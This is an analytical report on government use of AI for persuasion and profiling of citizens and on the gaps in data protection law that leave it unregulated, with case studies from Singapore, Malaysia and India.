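# Government AI persuasion and profiling outside the reach of data protection law

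## How data protection laws treat governments, and where they stop

Government AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence by ministries and other public bodies to write, test, choose or deliver messages meant to change what citizens believe or do. It often goes together with profiling, the automated use of information about people to infer their traits, opinions or likely behaviour. Data protection law is the law that applies most directly to profiling. It regulates the use of personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. Sweden enacted the first national data protection statute in 1973, and Greenleaf's *172 countries with data privacy laws* counted 172 countries with one by March 2025. *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, separately counted data protection frameworks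 in 179 of 240 jurisdictions. Neither count shows whether a given statute binds the state itself, and many statutes bind it only in part.

### A hypothetical campaign

In a hypothetical case, a ministry of labour has an unpopular plan to raise the retirement age from 65 to 67. Its communications office collects 200,000 public posts about the reform, along with the account names. Software sorts the authors into supporters, firm opponents and people who might change their minds, and records what worries the last group. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, then writes a different message for each group. The ministry buys advertisements on a social media platform to show each group its own message.

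The campaign has four steps: collect, infer, write and deliver. Sentiment monitoring is the use of machines to collect posts and class them by the attitude they express. Persuasive AI writes, chooses, tests or delivers messages meant to change beliefs or behaviour. Microtargeting means showing different messages to narrow groups chosen using data about them.

The campaign is invented, but parts of it exist. According to Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, the British government has a tool called Consult, which uses an OpenAI language model to sort citizens' replies to public consultations. This resembles the campaign's inferring step but is less intrusive, since people who answer a consultation intend the government to read their replies. As for the delivery step, Andrić and Kasirzadeh (2023), in *Reconciling Governmental Use of Online Targeting With Democracy*, discuss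 British public bodies that have bought targeted online advertising since at least 2015. They expect language models to make such campaigns faster and cheaper and to improve their content.

The ministry certainly uses personal data when it collects account names. An account name points to a person even if it is a pseudonym, and European law does not require a legal name. Bennett (2020), in *Personal Data Processing by and for Political Campaigns*, a study for the Council of Europe, explains that the test is whether someone can "single out" an individual, and that a device identifier may be enough to do so.

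The inferring step also uses personal data, and of a more delicate kind. According to Bennett, the British regulator considers a guess about a voter to be personal data once someone links it to an individual, even if the guess is wrong. The regulator was responding to political parties that used software to guess voters' ethnicity and age from their names, on the theory that a guess is not necessarily information about the voter. By the same reasoning, "might come round" is personal data when written next to an account name. Whether it also reveals a "political opinion", which would trigger stricter rules, is less certain. Bennett points out that the term could mean an ideology, a party allegiance or a view on a single policy, and that there has been very little legal analysis of which it is. A ministry would struggle to argue that grumbling about the retirement age reform is none of these,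 because parties fight elections over it.

Writing a persuasive message with AI may involve no personal data. For example, a government office could ask a model for 150 words addressed to manual workers in their fifties who worry about their backs, which identifies nobody. But if staff paste in one man's posts and ask for a reply that would persuade him, they are using his personal data.

Whether data protection law covers delivery depends on how the ministry buys the advertisements. Facebook, for example, lets an advertiser upload a scrambled list of phone numbers or email addresses, which the platform matches to its users. Because the list is used to find particular people, it is hard to call anonymous. The ministry can instead ask to reach everyone aged 50 to 60 in two industrial regions. It then holds no list, and the platform selects people from its own data. The ministry may still be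 responsible. Data protection law places responsibility on the controller, the body that decides why and how to use personal data, and in Europe two bodies that decide this together are joint controllers. The law is least likely, however, to cover the step in which AI writes the text.

### What the law would ask of the ministry

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) covers public authorities as well as companies and is a good guide to what full coverage would mean. Under it, the ministry needs a legal basis, one of six permitted grounds, for using personal data. It must also respect purpose limitation, the rule that a body that collected data for one purpose may not freely reuse it for another. Suppose the ministry wants to advertise a pension reform using addresses it collected to pay pensions. It would first have to weigh, among other things, how closely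 the two purposes are linked and how the reuse might affect the people concerned, unless they had consented or a suitable law authorised the reuse.

The GDPR gives more protection to sensitive data, which reveal matters such as political opinions, religion or health. It bans their use, with a list of exceptions. One exception covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". The ministry would surely invoke it for the posts, but it fits the label "might come round" much less well, because the author of a post never published that label.

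People in the ministry's database would have rights. Because the ministry took their data from a platform, it must tell them that it has the data, normally within a month and no later than its first communication with them. If notifying 200,000 account holders individually would take disproportionate effort, the ministry may skip those notices, but it must then protect people's interests in other ways, such as by publishing the information. Anyone may ask for a copy of the data the ministry holds about them, or object to its use on grounds particular to their situation. If someone objects, the ministry must stop using their data unless it can show compelling reasons to continue or needs the data for a legal claim.

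The right to object is absolute for direct marketing. Whether a government's advertisement for its own reform counts as direct marketing is arguable, though Bennett notes that a 1985 Council of Europe recommendation did not distinguish between commercial and political messages. The better-known right not to be subject to purely automated decisions would probably be of little use. It concerns decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and seeing one advertisement instead of another is unlikely to qualify.

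A data protection authority, the public regulator that enforces these rules, hears complaints. The GDPR requires it to be independent.

Governments seldom rely on consent, the best-known legal basis. One reason is practical, since most of the ministry's critics would refuse. The law also requires consent to be freely given, and the explanatory recitals of the European Union's regulation describe this as unlikely when a public authority is asking, because the two sides are so unequal. Public authorities also cannot use "legitimate interests", a flexible legal basis open to companies, when performing their tasks.

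The remaining legal basis is usually the public task. A public body may use personal data where this is necessary for a task in the public interest or for the exercise of official authority, provided that the task has a basis in law and that the law is proportionate to its aim. One general statute may support many operations, so an act requiring the ministry to inform the public about pensions might be enough. The dispute would then be over whether each use of the data is necessary. Inferring what particular critics think of a reform is hard to defend, because the ministry can explain the reform without knowing their views. Counting how many posts are hostile, and why, is easier to justify, and the ministry can delete the account names afterwards.

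### Six ways the law can miss the ministry

All this supposes that the law reaches the ministry. It may fail to do so in six ways.

A data protection statute can exempt public bodies. The main duties in Singapore's *Personal Data Protection Act 2012* (Parliament of Singapore, 2012) do not apply to "any public agency", a term that includes every ministry. They would not bind the labour ministry at any of its four steps, although separate rules on public-sector data would still apply.

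A statute can also cover public bodies but let the executive exempt them. The Parliament of India's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023) allows the central government to do this by issuing a notice, on grounds such as state security or public order. A law firm's analysis, ELP's *Government Exemptions and the Balance between Privacy and State Interests* (2026), says the act does not require these notices to have a time limit or safeguards. A security exemption would be odd for a labour ministry, but not for a police or intelligence body that read the same posts.

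Some statutes exempt data use for certain purposes. Brazil's general law, in IAPP's *Brazilian General Data Protection Law (LGPD, English translation)*, does not apply to data used "exclusively" for public safety, national defence, state security or criminal investigation. Because of the word "exclusively", on a plain reading the law still applies to a ministry that reads posts partly to watch for riots and partly to promote its reform.

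The gap in Brazil's law is also narrower than its text suggests. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/179* (2026) records that Brazil's Federal Supreme Court has held that the law's main principles and rights apply to all use of personal data by public authorities, including intelligence work. Even when data is used for security purposes, the Brazilian regulator can ask for a privacy impact assessment, which sets out a system's privacy risks and how the body responsible will address them. The regulator has also issued a technical note to the justice ministry on facial recognition in public spaces. The GDPR also excludes national security and policing, but a separate European directive governs police use of personal data.

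A fourth gap is that India's act does not apply to personal data that people have themselves made public. The act's own illustration is a person who blogs her views on social media. The ministry can therefore collect such posts without the act applying. It is less clear whether the exemption also covers what the ministry infers from them, because the blogger did not publish the ministry's guess about how to change her views. By contrast, Bennett cites the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, for the position that public posts remain protected under European law.

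Even in Europe, data protection law does not cover a message that a model writes from a description of a group, or targeting by neighbourhood if the figures behind it are truly anonymous. Bennett describes a French company, eXplain, which identifies the areas with the most persuadable voters so that a campaign can send canvassers there. He questions whether such products are as free of personal data as their sellers claim. If they are, a careful ministry could count attitudes, delete the names, write for broad groups and buy advertisements by age and region, and little of the GDPR would apply to it. The ministry would know much less about individual citizens, which is a large part of what data protection law is for, but the law would do nothing about whether the messages were honest.

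The fifth gap is the lack of a general data protection statute, as in the United States. The Privacy Act of 1974 governs many of the records that federal agencies keep about individuals, but anyone asking which law covers the ministry's four steps would have to piece the answer together from separate statutes and the Constitution.

Lastly, a law may apply in full and make no difference because nobody enforces it. Hungary is the country to test this on. The GDPR binds Hungarian ministries just as it binds Danish ones, so a Hungarian ministry that reused public-service data to campaign could not claim that the regulation exempts governments. The law's effect would depend on whether the regulator acted, which only the record of its decisions can show.

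Microtargeting makes enforcement difficult anywhere. People see the advertisements meant for them but not the ones their neighbours get, so they rarely know there is anything to complain about. British campaigns ran this way for years, and Andrić and Kasirzadeh write that civil society was largely unaware of how common they were until academic researchers documented them.

### The case for exempting governments

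A state exemption is a legal provision that frees a public body, or one of its purposes, from some or all data protection duties. There are respectable reasons for having some exemptions.

Investigations are the obvious case for exempting governments from some data protection rules, because a fraud investigator who had to notify suspects and hand over their files on request would catch few of them. The GDPR lets EU member states restrict people's rights by law for security, criminal investigation and other public interests, as long as the restriction is necessary and proportionate. That law must also specify, where relevant, details such as which data it covers, how long the state may keep them and what safeguards prevent abuse. The need for secrecy is a good reason to delay telling a suspect, but a weak reason for a ministry not to tell 200,000 people that it has been sorting them by their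 views on pensions.

Emergencies raise a different problem because officials who have to warn people about a flood or trace the spread of a disease do not have time to collect consent. European and Indian law both address this by supplying another legal basis for using the data. The GDPR's recitals mention monitoring epidemics, and Indian law provides for health services during an outbreak and help during a disaster. In each case the rest of the statute, including the duty to keep data secure, can continue to apply. Emergencies therefore show why officials need a legal basis they can use immediately, but it is much less clear why they should also need an exemption.

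Governments also have a duty to inform the public. A ministry that changes the retirement age has to tell people, and it wastes public money if most of the people it tells will never be affected. Targeting can also do some good. The UK's National Crime Agency showed advertisements to young people who searched for illegal hacking services, warning them of the consequences, and Andrić and Kasirzadeh, critics of government targeting, accept that there is evidence the campaign reduced cybercrime. But informing people is already a public task, for which the GDPR provides a legal basis, so the duty to inform is a poor reason to exempt ministries from the law. The duty also doesn't cover everything a communications office may want to say. Bennett observes that the line between official communication and electoral campaigning is not always clear, and a message about a reform that parliament has yet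 to pass is close to that line.

A broader argument is that the state differs from companies and needs separate rules. Singapore's Ministry of Communications and Information made this argument to parliament in *MCI's response to PQ on public agencies' exemption from PDPA* (2019), after an opposition member asked whether the exemption should end. The ministry argued that citizens expect public agencies to work together, while nobody expects that of rival firms. For example, an official with access to other agencies' data can quickly check whether someone is eligible for financial help, and the applicant has fewer documents to bring. The ministry added that public agencies have their own data rules, with regular mandatory audits and criminal penalties for officials who misuse data.

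The argument from convenient services has some merit, since people who apply for assistance generally want the office to have their details. But they have not asked a communications office to use the same data to work out how to persuade them, and convenience does not justify that use. The ministry's answer on safeguards mentions no regulator outside the government to whom a citizen could complain.

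## Singapore and Malaysia: governments left out of the data protection act

Singapore and Malaysia both exempt the state outright from their data protection acts. Section 4(1)(c) of the act that Singapore's Parliament passed in 2012 exempts "any public agency", which includes ministries, tribunals and any statutory body that the minister names in the official gazette. Section 3(1) of Malaysia's Personal Data Protection Act 2010, which the Cyber Policy Portal reproduces, reads: "This Act shall not apply to the Federal Government and State Governments."

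Both countries have since amended their acts and kept the exemption. Singapore's act once also exempted any organisation acting on behalf of a public agency, as Proteus-Cyber's copy of the older text shows. The Parliament of Singapore's *Personal Data Protection (Amendment) Bill* (2020) removed that part of the exemption. A data analytics firm is therefore no longer exempt just because it works for a ministry, though firms that only process data for a client under a written contract may have few duties beyond security and limits on retention. The law firm Linklaters still lists the federal and state governments as excluded in its guide to Malaysia's amended act.

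Malaysia's act also protects personal data only in connection with commercial transactions, as Linklaters points out. Deleting section 3(1) would probably not bring a ministry's information campaign under the act, since the ministry is not selling anything. It is less clear whether "Federal Government" includes government agencies. The law firm Azmi & Associates raises the question in *Malaysian Personal Data Protection Act 2010* and finds no court case that settles it.

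Abu Bakar Munir of Universiti Malaya's law faculty said that no other country has a clause leaving the government out of its data protection act, according to Daily Express' *Why shouldn't PDPA apply to government, asks expert* (2023). That is a sweeping claim about more than 160 statutes. A government can also get a similar result by other means, such as India's exemptions by executive notice.

### The rules that apply instead

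Under Singapore's Public Sector (Governance) Act 2018, a minister may direct public agencies to share data for any of seven purposes, which are listed in the digital ministry's *Amendments To Public Sector (Governance) Act To Better Serve Singaporeans* (2026). Some are narrow, such as keeping services running in a disruption, but others are very broad, such as improving the effectiveness of policies, "whether by carrying out data analytics work or otherwise". A ministry could argue that knowing who opposes a reform, and why, makes the policy more effective. The list doesn't mention persuasion. Amendments that parliament passed in January 2026 extend sharing to outside partners such as charities, and make clear that agencies may use data for the seven purposes as well as share it.

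In the text of the act that the Commonwealth publishes, section 7 makes it a crime for an official to disclose information if the official knows that no data-sharing direction authorises the disclosure, or is reckless about whether one does. The maximum penalty is a fine of S$5,000 and two years in prison. The section deters officials from leaking files, but it would not apply to an official who profiled citizens on a superior's instructions and kept the results inside the ministry.

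The everyday rules are in internal Instruction Manuals. Smart Nation Singapore's *Government Personal Data Protection Policies* (2020), a published version of the government's personal data rules, allows agencies to collect and use data without consent in listed circumstances. Privacy Laws & Business, a specialist publisher, had earlier objected that the content of the public-sector code was unknown and that the code was unenforceable. Publication partly answers the first objection but not the second.

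Under these rules, citizens have no independent body to complain to. In her reply to the January debate, the minister of state told people with concerns to approach the agency or the outside partner, or to use the government's incident reporting platform (Lau, 2026, *Closing Speech By MOS Jasmin Lau*). The Personal Data Protection Commission can fine a partner company, but the duties it enforces do not bind the ministry that supplied the data. Privacy Laws & Business also did not regard the commission as independent, because it is a branch of a government department.

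Lau also rejected an opt-out from sharing for citizens and postponed a decision on publishing a list of partners. In *Speech by Kenneth Tiong on the Public Sector (Governance) (Amendment) Bill*, Tiong (2026), an opposition member who supported the bill, had asked for a public register of data-sharing directions to private bodies, like Australia's, and a formal review within five years.

Malaysia's Data Sharing Act came into force on 28 April 2025. It covers federal agencies but not the states. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia Parliament passes Data Sharing Bill 2024* (2025), those agencies include the police and armed forces. The official guide, the National Digital Department's *Data Sharing Act 2025 [Act 864]*, sets out the procedure. An agency requesting data must specify what it wants and for what purpose, and explain how it will store, use and destroy the data. The agency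 that holds the data normally has 14 days to agree, agree with conditions or refuse.

A National Data Sharing Committee supervises the system. The digital minister appoints its members, the ministry's most senior official chairs it, and the Personal Data Protection Department has one seat among many held by other parts of government. Accounts of the committee's role differ. The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper, quoted the digital minister as saying that the committee would strictly evaluate each application. Under the department's guide, the agency holding the data decides on each application, and the committee handles policy, supervision and disputes that agencies cannot settle between themselves. The guide has no procedure for citizens' complaints.

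Malaysia's penalties are much heavier than Singapore's. An outside party that mishandles shared data faces a fine of up to RM1 million, five years in prison, or both, according to *Malaysia*, by the law firm DFDL. But the act regulates sharing between agencies. A ministry that analyses public posts or records it already holds doesn't need to request data, so the committee has nothing to check under the act.

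### TraceTogether

Singapore's contact-tracing programme is a good test of whether a government can be trusted to keep a promise that no statute backs. TraceTogether began in March 2020 as a phone app that used Bluetooth to record which other users had been nearby. In June the government announced a small token for people without suitable phones. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, wanted more people to join voluntarily, and the South China Morning Post reported his assurance that the data were "only used for contact tracing".

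Singh (2021), the leader of the opposition, later recounted that participation in TraceTogether was around 50% in early December 2020 and reportedly passed 70% on 21 December. On 4 January 2021, a member of parliament asked whether the police could use the data. Tan (2021), in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, answered for the home affairs ministry that they could, because the Criminal Procedure Code let them obtain any data for a criminal investigation.

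The next day Balakrishnan told parliament, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier" (*Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, 2021). He pointed out that the police could also obtain phone and bank records, and asked members to accept that a murder or terrorism inquiry might need the data. On 6 January the government added a note to that effect to its June 2020 factsheet. On 8 January it acknowledged its error and promised a law (MDDI, *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions*, 2021).

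Parliament passed that law in February under an urgent procedure. The Parliament of Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021) let public agencies use the data only for contact tracing, and let the police use it only for investigations and prosecutions in seven categories of serious offence, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape. People could lawfully refuse an order that broke these limits. An official who misused the data faced a fine of up to S$20,000, four times the maximum under the Public Sector (Governance) Act, or two years in prison, or both. The agencies had to delete the data once the minister decided the system was no longer needed. By April 2022 the police had requested TraceTogether data only once, according to Shanmugam's *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* (2022).

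Five years later, Tiong told parliament that citizens had felt misled. Lau replied that the government had come to parliament and explained itself, that people went on using TraceTogether, and that "the system worked as it should". Participation had continued to rise, from 78% on 5 January to more than 80% by 1 February, according to government figures. But those figures count people who had downloaded the app or collected a token, which people may do in a pandemic whether or not they trust the police with the data.

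Balakrishnan's assurance failed, even if he gave it in good faith, because a minister's statement could not override the Criminal Procedure Code. Extending the data protection act to ministries would not have been enough either, because under section 4(6) any other written law prevails where it conflicts with the act. The February law succeeded because its limits applied "despite any other written law". Anyone offered a similar promise about, for example, health records and government advertising would want to know which statutes already allow the use and whether the promise overrides them.

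### What the public record shows about AI

Singapore's Public Transport Council, which regulates fares, monitors public sentiment by running social media posts through a platform called Resonance Social. *Digital Ground-Sensing of Commuter's Sentiments*, an account by A*STAR, the public research agency that built the platform, dates it to April 2020 and the addition of a large language model to 2024. The council used the platform in the 2023 and 2024 fare reviews. Time spent interpreting a dataset fell from about two hours to five minutes, and accuracy rose from 59% to 73%.

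An error rate of about one in four may be tolerable for roughly gauging public opinion, but it would be much worse in a file on a named commuter. A\*STAR describes no such files and no messages aimed at individuals. It calls the platform a core tool for "public sentiment monitoring and strategic communications" and reports that the council has recommended it to other transport agencies. The council is a statutory board, so the data protection act exempts it only if the minister has listed it.

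In Malaysia the clearest evidence concerns the policing of online posts. The communications regulator (MCMC) uses AI to detect "provocativeness". Staff check the results because the software handles local culture and informal language poorly, a senior official explained in The Star's *The human touch still required, says MCMC man* (2024). By 22 April 2024 the regulator had flagged 65,650 posts as inflammatory, and 48,696 had been removed. In February 2026 the communications minister told parliament that MCMC monitors social media discussions "of public interest" as well as crime and threats, and gives the police "profiling information", according to The Vibes' *Malaysia strengthens online governance, digital infrastructure, and media oversight* (2026). The minister's reported remarks do not make clear whether this means inferences about a person's character or just account details.

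*Govt says AI won't replace teachers* (Dzulqarnain, 2026) covers what the education and unity ministries told parliament about how they are adopting AI. Its headline refers to "making sure netizens behave".

The Malaysian government also has an AI chatbot, AIFA, that answers questions on WhatsApp about whether a story is true. The Sun reported it as a response to a survey showing how many Malaysians get their news on WhatsApp. A fact-checking service is meant to change beliefs, so it falls within a broad definition of persuasive AI, but people choose to consult it. *Communications Ministry Expands Internet Security, Continues To Strengthen Information Delivery In 2026* (Izmir, 2025) reports that the communications ministry planned to tailor official information to "target groups" in 2026. The minister talked about learning which platforms each audience uses, and did not mention AI or personal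 data. *From ceramah to chatbots* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes Malaysian political parties using AI tools to analyse voters and engage them, but the parties' methods are not evidence of what ministries do.

There is no public evidence that either government uses AI to write different messages for groups it has picked out using personal data. This is less reassuring than it would be in a country whose data protection act covers ministries. A Singaporean who suspects that a ministry has classed her as a critic has no right under the act to a copy of her data, and the commission cannot use the act's main duties to investigate the ministry for her. A Malaysian is in the same position. Without complaints and investigations, journalists have no published decisions to read. The public learns mostly from officials, when they answer a question in parliament or, like A\*STAR, publicise a project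 they are proud of. This is no reason to assume that secret campaigns exist, but the lack of evidence is only weak grounds for ruling them out.

### The governments' defence

Malaysia defends its Data Sharing Act much as Singapore defended its exemption in 2019, by pointing to safeguards and better services. Singapore also says its public-sector standards are in some respects stricter than those for companies. Malay Mail (2025) gives Singapore's usual example, criminal penalties for individual officials, and notes that Singapore tightened its safeguards after hackers stole the data of 1.5 million patients in 2018.

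The example has been weaker since the 2020 amendments, which gave the data protection act its own offence for individuals who disclose personal data without authority, whether a company or a public agency holds the data (section 48D, in LawPlayer's copy). Companies also face fines of up to 10% of annual turnover, according to Tiong, while ministries face nothing comparable under the act. Separate rules can still be strict, as they were in the TraceTogether law, which Singapore wrote in a month.

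The case for sharing data is stronger. Singapore can pay out some household support automatically because agencies exchange records, and Malaysia's digital minister expects similar gains. Lau objected that an opt-out would make the data incomplete and hide people's needs, so the state might provide too little for the groups who most need help. That is a good reason to keep everyone in the figures used to plan social services, but it does not apply to an opt-out only from persuasion, which would leave those figures complete.

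## India: agencies that the government may exempt by notice

Unlike the data protection acts of Singapore and Malaysia, India's 2023 act covers the government. It applies to any "person" who decides why and how to use digital personal data, and it defines a person to include the state. But the central government can exempt an agency from the whole act by publishing a notice, and other exemptions apply without a notice.

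Most of the act is not yet in force. In November 2025 the government brought into force the sections that create a regulator, the Data Protection Board of India. The duties of controllers, the rights of individuals and the exemptions take effect eighteen months later, on 13 May 2027 according to *India's GDPR-Inspired Privacy Law Leaves State Power Unchecked* (Anandan, 2026). The *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, 2025), which fill in the act's details, follow the same schedule.

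Until then the main provision in force is section 43A of the Information Technology Act 2000. It makes companies pay compensation for careless handling of sensitive data and does not cover ministries. No general data protection statute therefore bound the ministry that set out to profile social media users in 2018, or the other ministry that sent the prime minister's letter to people's phones in 2024.

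### What the act will ask of a ministry

From May 2027 a ministry will need either a person's consent or one of the act's listed "legitimate uses" to process that person's data. Two of these uses are written mainly for the state.

Section 7(b) lets the state use personal data to provide a subsidy, benefit, service, certificate, licence or permit. The person must have agreed earlier to the state using her data for any of these purposes, or the data must come from a government database that the central government has named in a notice. In the act's example, a pregnant woman signs up for maternity benefits, and the government then checks whether she qualifies for anything else. The Rules require the state to use only the data it needs, tell the person about the use, and give her a contact for questions.

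This is a loose form of purpose limitation. The government can reuse data from one benefit for another, but only to provide a benefit. Telling the woman that she qualifies for a food subsidy clearly fits that purpose, but telling her how much the government has done for mothers does not.

A ministry with something to promote would more likely rely on section 7(c), which covers "any function under any law". The ministry would have to identify a law that gives it the function, and government publicity often rests on executive policy alone. The Rules distinguish benefits provided "under law" from those provided "under policy", and section 7(c) mentions only law. There is a decent argument that an ordinary persuasion campaign falls outside section 7(c), though no court has yet considered it.

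The citizen would have trouble making that argument, because her rights depend heavily on consent. A controller must give notice when it asks for consent. She can demand a summary of her data only from a controller to which she gave consent or volunteered the data for a stated purpose. A ministry that relies on section 7(c) doesn't owe her the notice or the summary, though the GDPR would normally entitle her to both.

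Section 17(4) also exempts the state from erasing data that has served its purpose, and from correcting data that it does not use to make a decision affecting the person. Suppose a ministry wrongly records a woman as an opponent of its pension reform and uses the record only to choose which advertisement she sees. The ministry could say that showing her an advertisement is not a decision that affects her, and leave the error in place.

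The label would also get no special protection as a political opinion. As Anandan points out, a 2019 version of the bill listed caste, tribe and religious or political belief as sensitive data, but the 2023 act has no such category. The act bans targeted advertising only when it is directed at children, and that ban has exceptions.

### The exemptions

Section 17(2)(a) allows the central government to exempt any "instrumentality of the State" by notice. The permitted grounds are sovereignty and integrity, state security, friendly relations with foreign states, public order, and preventing incitement to serious offences connected with these. An exempt agency does not have to follow any part of the act, including the duty to keep data secure.

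The wording leaves unclear whether the grounds apply to the government's reasons for issuing the notice or to the agency's use of the data. On the first reading, an agency exempted for security reasons is exempt in everything it does, including public relations. On the second, its public relations campaigns would still fall under the act. The second reading protects citizens more, but a court would have to adopt it.

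The exemption also covers the central government's own use of any data that the exempt agency passes on. If an intelligence agency gave a ministry a list of people who criticise the ministry's policies, the ministry's use of the list would fall outside the act on a plain reading. This part of section 17(2)(a) is the most relevant to persuasion, since ministries often run advertising campaigns and intelligence agencies seldom do.

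The government cannot exempt an agency in secret, because the act defines a notification as one published in the official gazette. But it does not have to put the notice before parliament, as it must with the Rules. The law firm Economic Laws Practice (2026) explains that once the exemption applies, the Board has no power to hear a complaint, because the agency has no duty left to breach.

The police may never need such a notice. Section 17(1)(c) removes most duties, and all individual rights, where anyone uses personal data "in the interest of" preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting an offence or any other breach of law. Only general responsibility for compliance and the duty to keep data secure remain. The neighbouring exemptions for legal claims and for courts apply where the use is "necessary", but section 17(1)(c) does not include that word.

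Section 17(1)(c) also lacks the word "exclusively" that limits Brazil's exemption. A police force that collects posts to spot incitement, and then uses them to plan messages calming the public, could claim that both steps help prevent crime. The claim is weaker for a campaign to improve the force's reputation.

For sentiment monitoring, the most important provision is probably section 3(c)(ii), the exclusion for data that people have themselves made public. The provision has edges, though:

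- It covers what a person has published about herself. If a neighbour posts that she attended a protest, the neighbour has made that public and she has not, so her data stays under the act.
- It does not cover emails, private messages or posts limited to friends.
- It does cover data that someone else has a legal duty to publish. The electoral roll is a likely example, and it would give a ministry names to match with the posts.

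Section 17(2)(b) could also help a communications office. It exempts data needed for research or statistics from the act, provided that nobody uses the data to make a decision about a particular person and the work meets standards in the Rules. An office could probably rely on this exemption to count how many people oppose a reform, but probably not to pick out the opponents who should receive a message.

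Under section 17(5), the central government has five years in which it may declare that any provision does not apply to a controller or class of controllers. The section lists no grounds for such an exemption, which lasts as long as the notice specifies. The five years should run to May 2032, because the act counts each section's "commencement" from the day that section comes into force. Start-ups are the obvious beneficiaries, but nothing in the text prevents the government from exempting a ministry.

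### Who has an exemption, and who would object

No agency appears to have been exempted by notice yet. As of September 2026, *Notifications, corrigenda and official documents*, a running list of official documents under the act kept by the compliance company MYND Solution, included no notice under section 17(2)(a). A private list could be incomplete, but section 17 does not come into force until May 2027, so an earlier notice could not have exempted anyone from duties that had not begun.

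The newest item on that list is a circular about appointing the Board's chairperson and members. The act requires the Board to function as an independent body, but it also has the central government appoint the members for two-year terms, with the possibility of another term. Under the rules of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, a committee of three senior officials and two experts recommends candidates for chairperson. A committee of two officials and two experts, chaired by the ministry's top official, recommends candidates for the other seats. A member hoping for a second term would have to consider the ministry's role in appointments before ruling against it.

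The Board can open an inquiry into a controller's misuse of data after a complaint, a reference from a government, a court's direction or a report of a data breach. The act gives it no general power to open one on its own initiative, for example after a press report. This is a practical weakness because people who do not know that a ministry has profiled them will not complain. Those who complain on a suspicion take a small risk, because the Board may impose costs for a complaint it considers false or frivolous.

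Fines are also a weak deterrent for a central ministry. The maximum is 500 million rupees for most breaches and 2.5 billion for failing to secure data, which is enough to frighten a company. But fines are paid into the central government's main account, so a central ministry's fine would stay within the central government, though a published decision would still embarrass the ministry.

### The Social Media Communication Hub

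The clearest Indian plan to combine monitoring with persuasion dates from 2018, before the present generation of language models. In April of that year, the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting invited bids, through a state-owned engineering company, for a Social Media Communication Hub. The ministry wanted software to collect emails and posts on the large platforms and gauge opinion from them. It also wanted profiles of the people driving discussion and the ability to send personalised messages. The aims in the tender documents included giving online discussion of India a positive slant and encouraging nationalist feeling.

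The plan included three of the four steps in the labour ministry's imaginary campaign: collect, infer and deliver. People would have had to do the fourth, writing the messages, and at that time the number of writers would have limited how many different messages the ministry could send. A language model would largely remove that limit.

Mahua Moitra, then a member of West Bengal's state legislature, challenged the tender in the Supreme Court. On 13 July 2018 the court asked the government to respond, and Justice D.Y. Chandrachud warned that the project would be like creating a "surveillance state". Three weeks later the government's chief lawyer told the court that the government was withdrawing the tender and would review the policy, and the court closed the case.

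Moitra got the result she wanted, but the court issued no judgment. Chandrachud's phrase was a remark during a hearing, so it binds nobody, and a future government could issue a similar tender without having to distinguish a precedent. There is evidence that official monitoring began in 2016, two years before the tender, and the withdrawal does not show that it stopped. Dropping the plan for a larger system did not commit the government to stop reading what citizens post.

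The 2023 act would cover only some of the Hub's activities. Reading emails would need a legal basis because the people who wrote them have not published them, but gathering public posts would not need one. The profiles are a less clear case. If the government argued that a profile built only from public posts is itself public data, a court would have to decide whether section 3(c)(ii) exempts only the posts or also anything software can produce from them.

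### Viksit Bharat Sampark

In mid-March 2024, people across India received a WhatsApp message from an account called Viksit Bharat Sampark, roughly "Developed India Contact". It contained a letter from Prime Minister Narendra Modi that praised his government's programmes and asked for suggestions. On 16 March the Election Commission announced the dates of the general election, which brought its Model Code of Conduct into force. The code restricts the use of public office and public money for campaigning.

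Messages kept arriving, and opposition politicians and others complained. On 21 March the commission ordered the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology to stop delivery at once and report back. The ministry said it had sent the letters before the code applied and that some had arrived late because of technical limits.

Election rules stopped the messages, and privacy law played no part. The code applies only around elections, so if every letter had arrived a week earlier, the commission would have had no code to enforce, even though the ministry would have used the same phone numbers for the same purpose. The order also did not address where the ministry got the numbers, which a data protection authority would have asked first.

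The government has not publicly answered that question, and officials refused requests about the campaign made under the Right to Information Act, India's freedom of information law. The numbers may have come from records of people who receive benefits, which would make the letter a case of reusing public-service data for campaigning. They may also have come from a less troubling source, for example people who had signed up for government updates. Without knowing the source, nobody outside government can say whether the ministry broke a promise to the people who gave their numbers.

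The case is also limited evidence about AI. Sending a standard letter to very many phones is mass persuasion, but there is no sign that software wrote the letter or chose different versions for different readers.

If the ministry repeated the exercise after May 2027, it would need a legal basis. Section 7(b) would be hard to apply to a letter that provided no benefit, and to rely on section 7(c), the ministry would have to name a law that made sending the letter a government function. The recipients might therefore have a good case. But unless they had given the ministry their consent or volunteered their numbers to it, they would have no right under the act to ask what it held about them. Any complaint would go to the Board, and the same ministry chairs the selection committee for the Board's members.

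The 2023 act has also made it harder for citizens to use the Right to Information Act to find out what the state holds about them. Section 44(3), already in force, changed that act so that officials may withhold any "information which relates to personal information". Previously they had to consider whether the public interest justified disclosure. Section 8(2) of the Right to Information Act still allows officials to release exempt information when the public interest outweighs the harm, and the name of the database from which a ministry took millions of phone numbers is not obviously personal information about anybody. Anandan therefore goes a little too far in concluding that this route "has been closed", although officials who want to refuse a request now have a broader phrase to quote.

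### Police monitoring in Hyderabad and Delhi

Police in the southern city of Hyderabad have contracted for an AI system to monitor public sentiment. The contract is not evidence that officers use the results to write or target messages.

How the act will apply to the system depends on how officers use it. Public posts are outside the act wherever they come from. For other data, such as residents' complaints to the police, the force can rely on section 17(1)(c) if it is looking for offences. If it only wants to know what people think of the police, that exemption fits badly, and the force would need to connect the work to one of its statutory functions.

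Only the central government can grant a blanket exemption, by issuing a notice under section 17(2)(a) of the act. It may also exempt agencies of state governments, because the act uses the Constitution's broad definition of "the State". The government of Telangana, the state whose capital is Hyderabad, could not exempt its own police.

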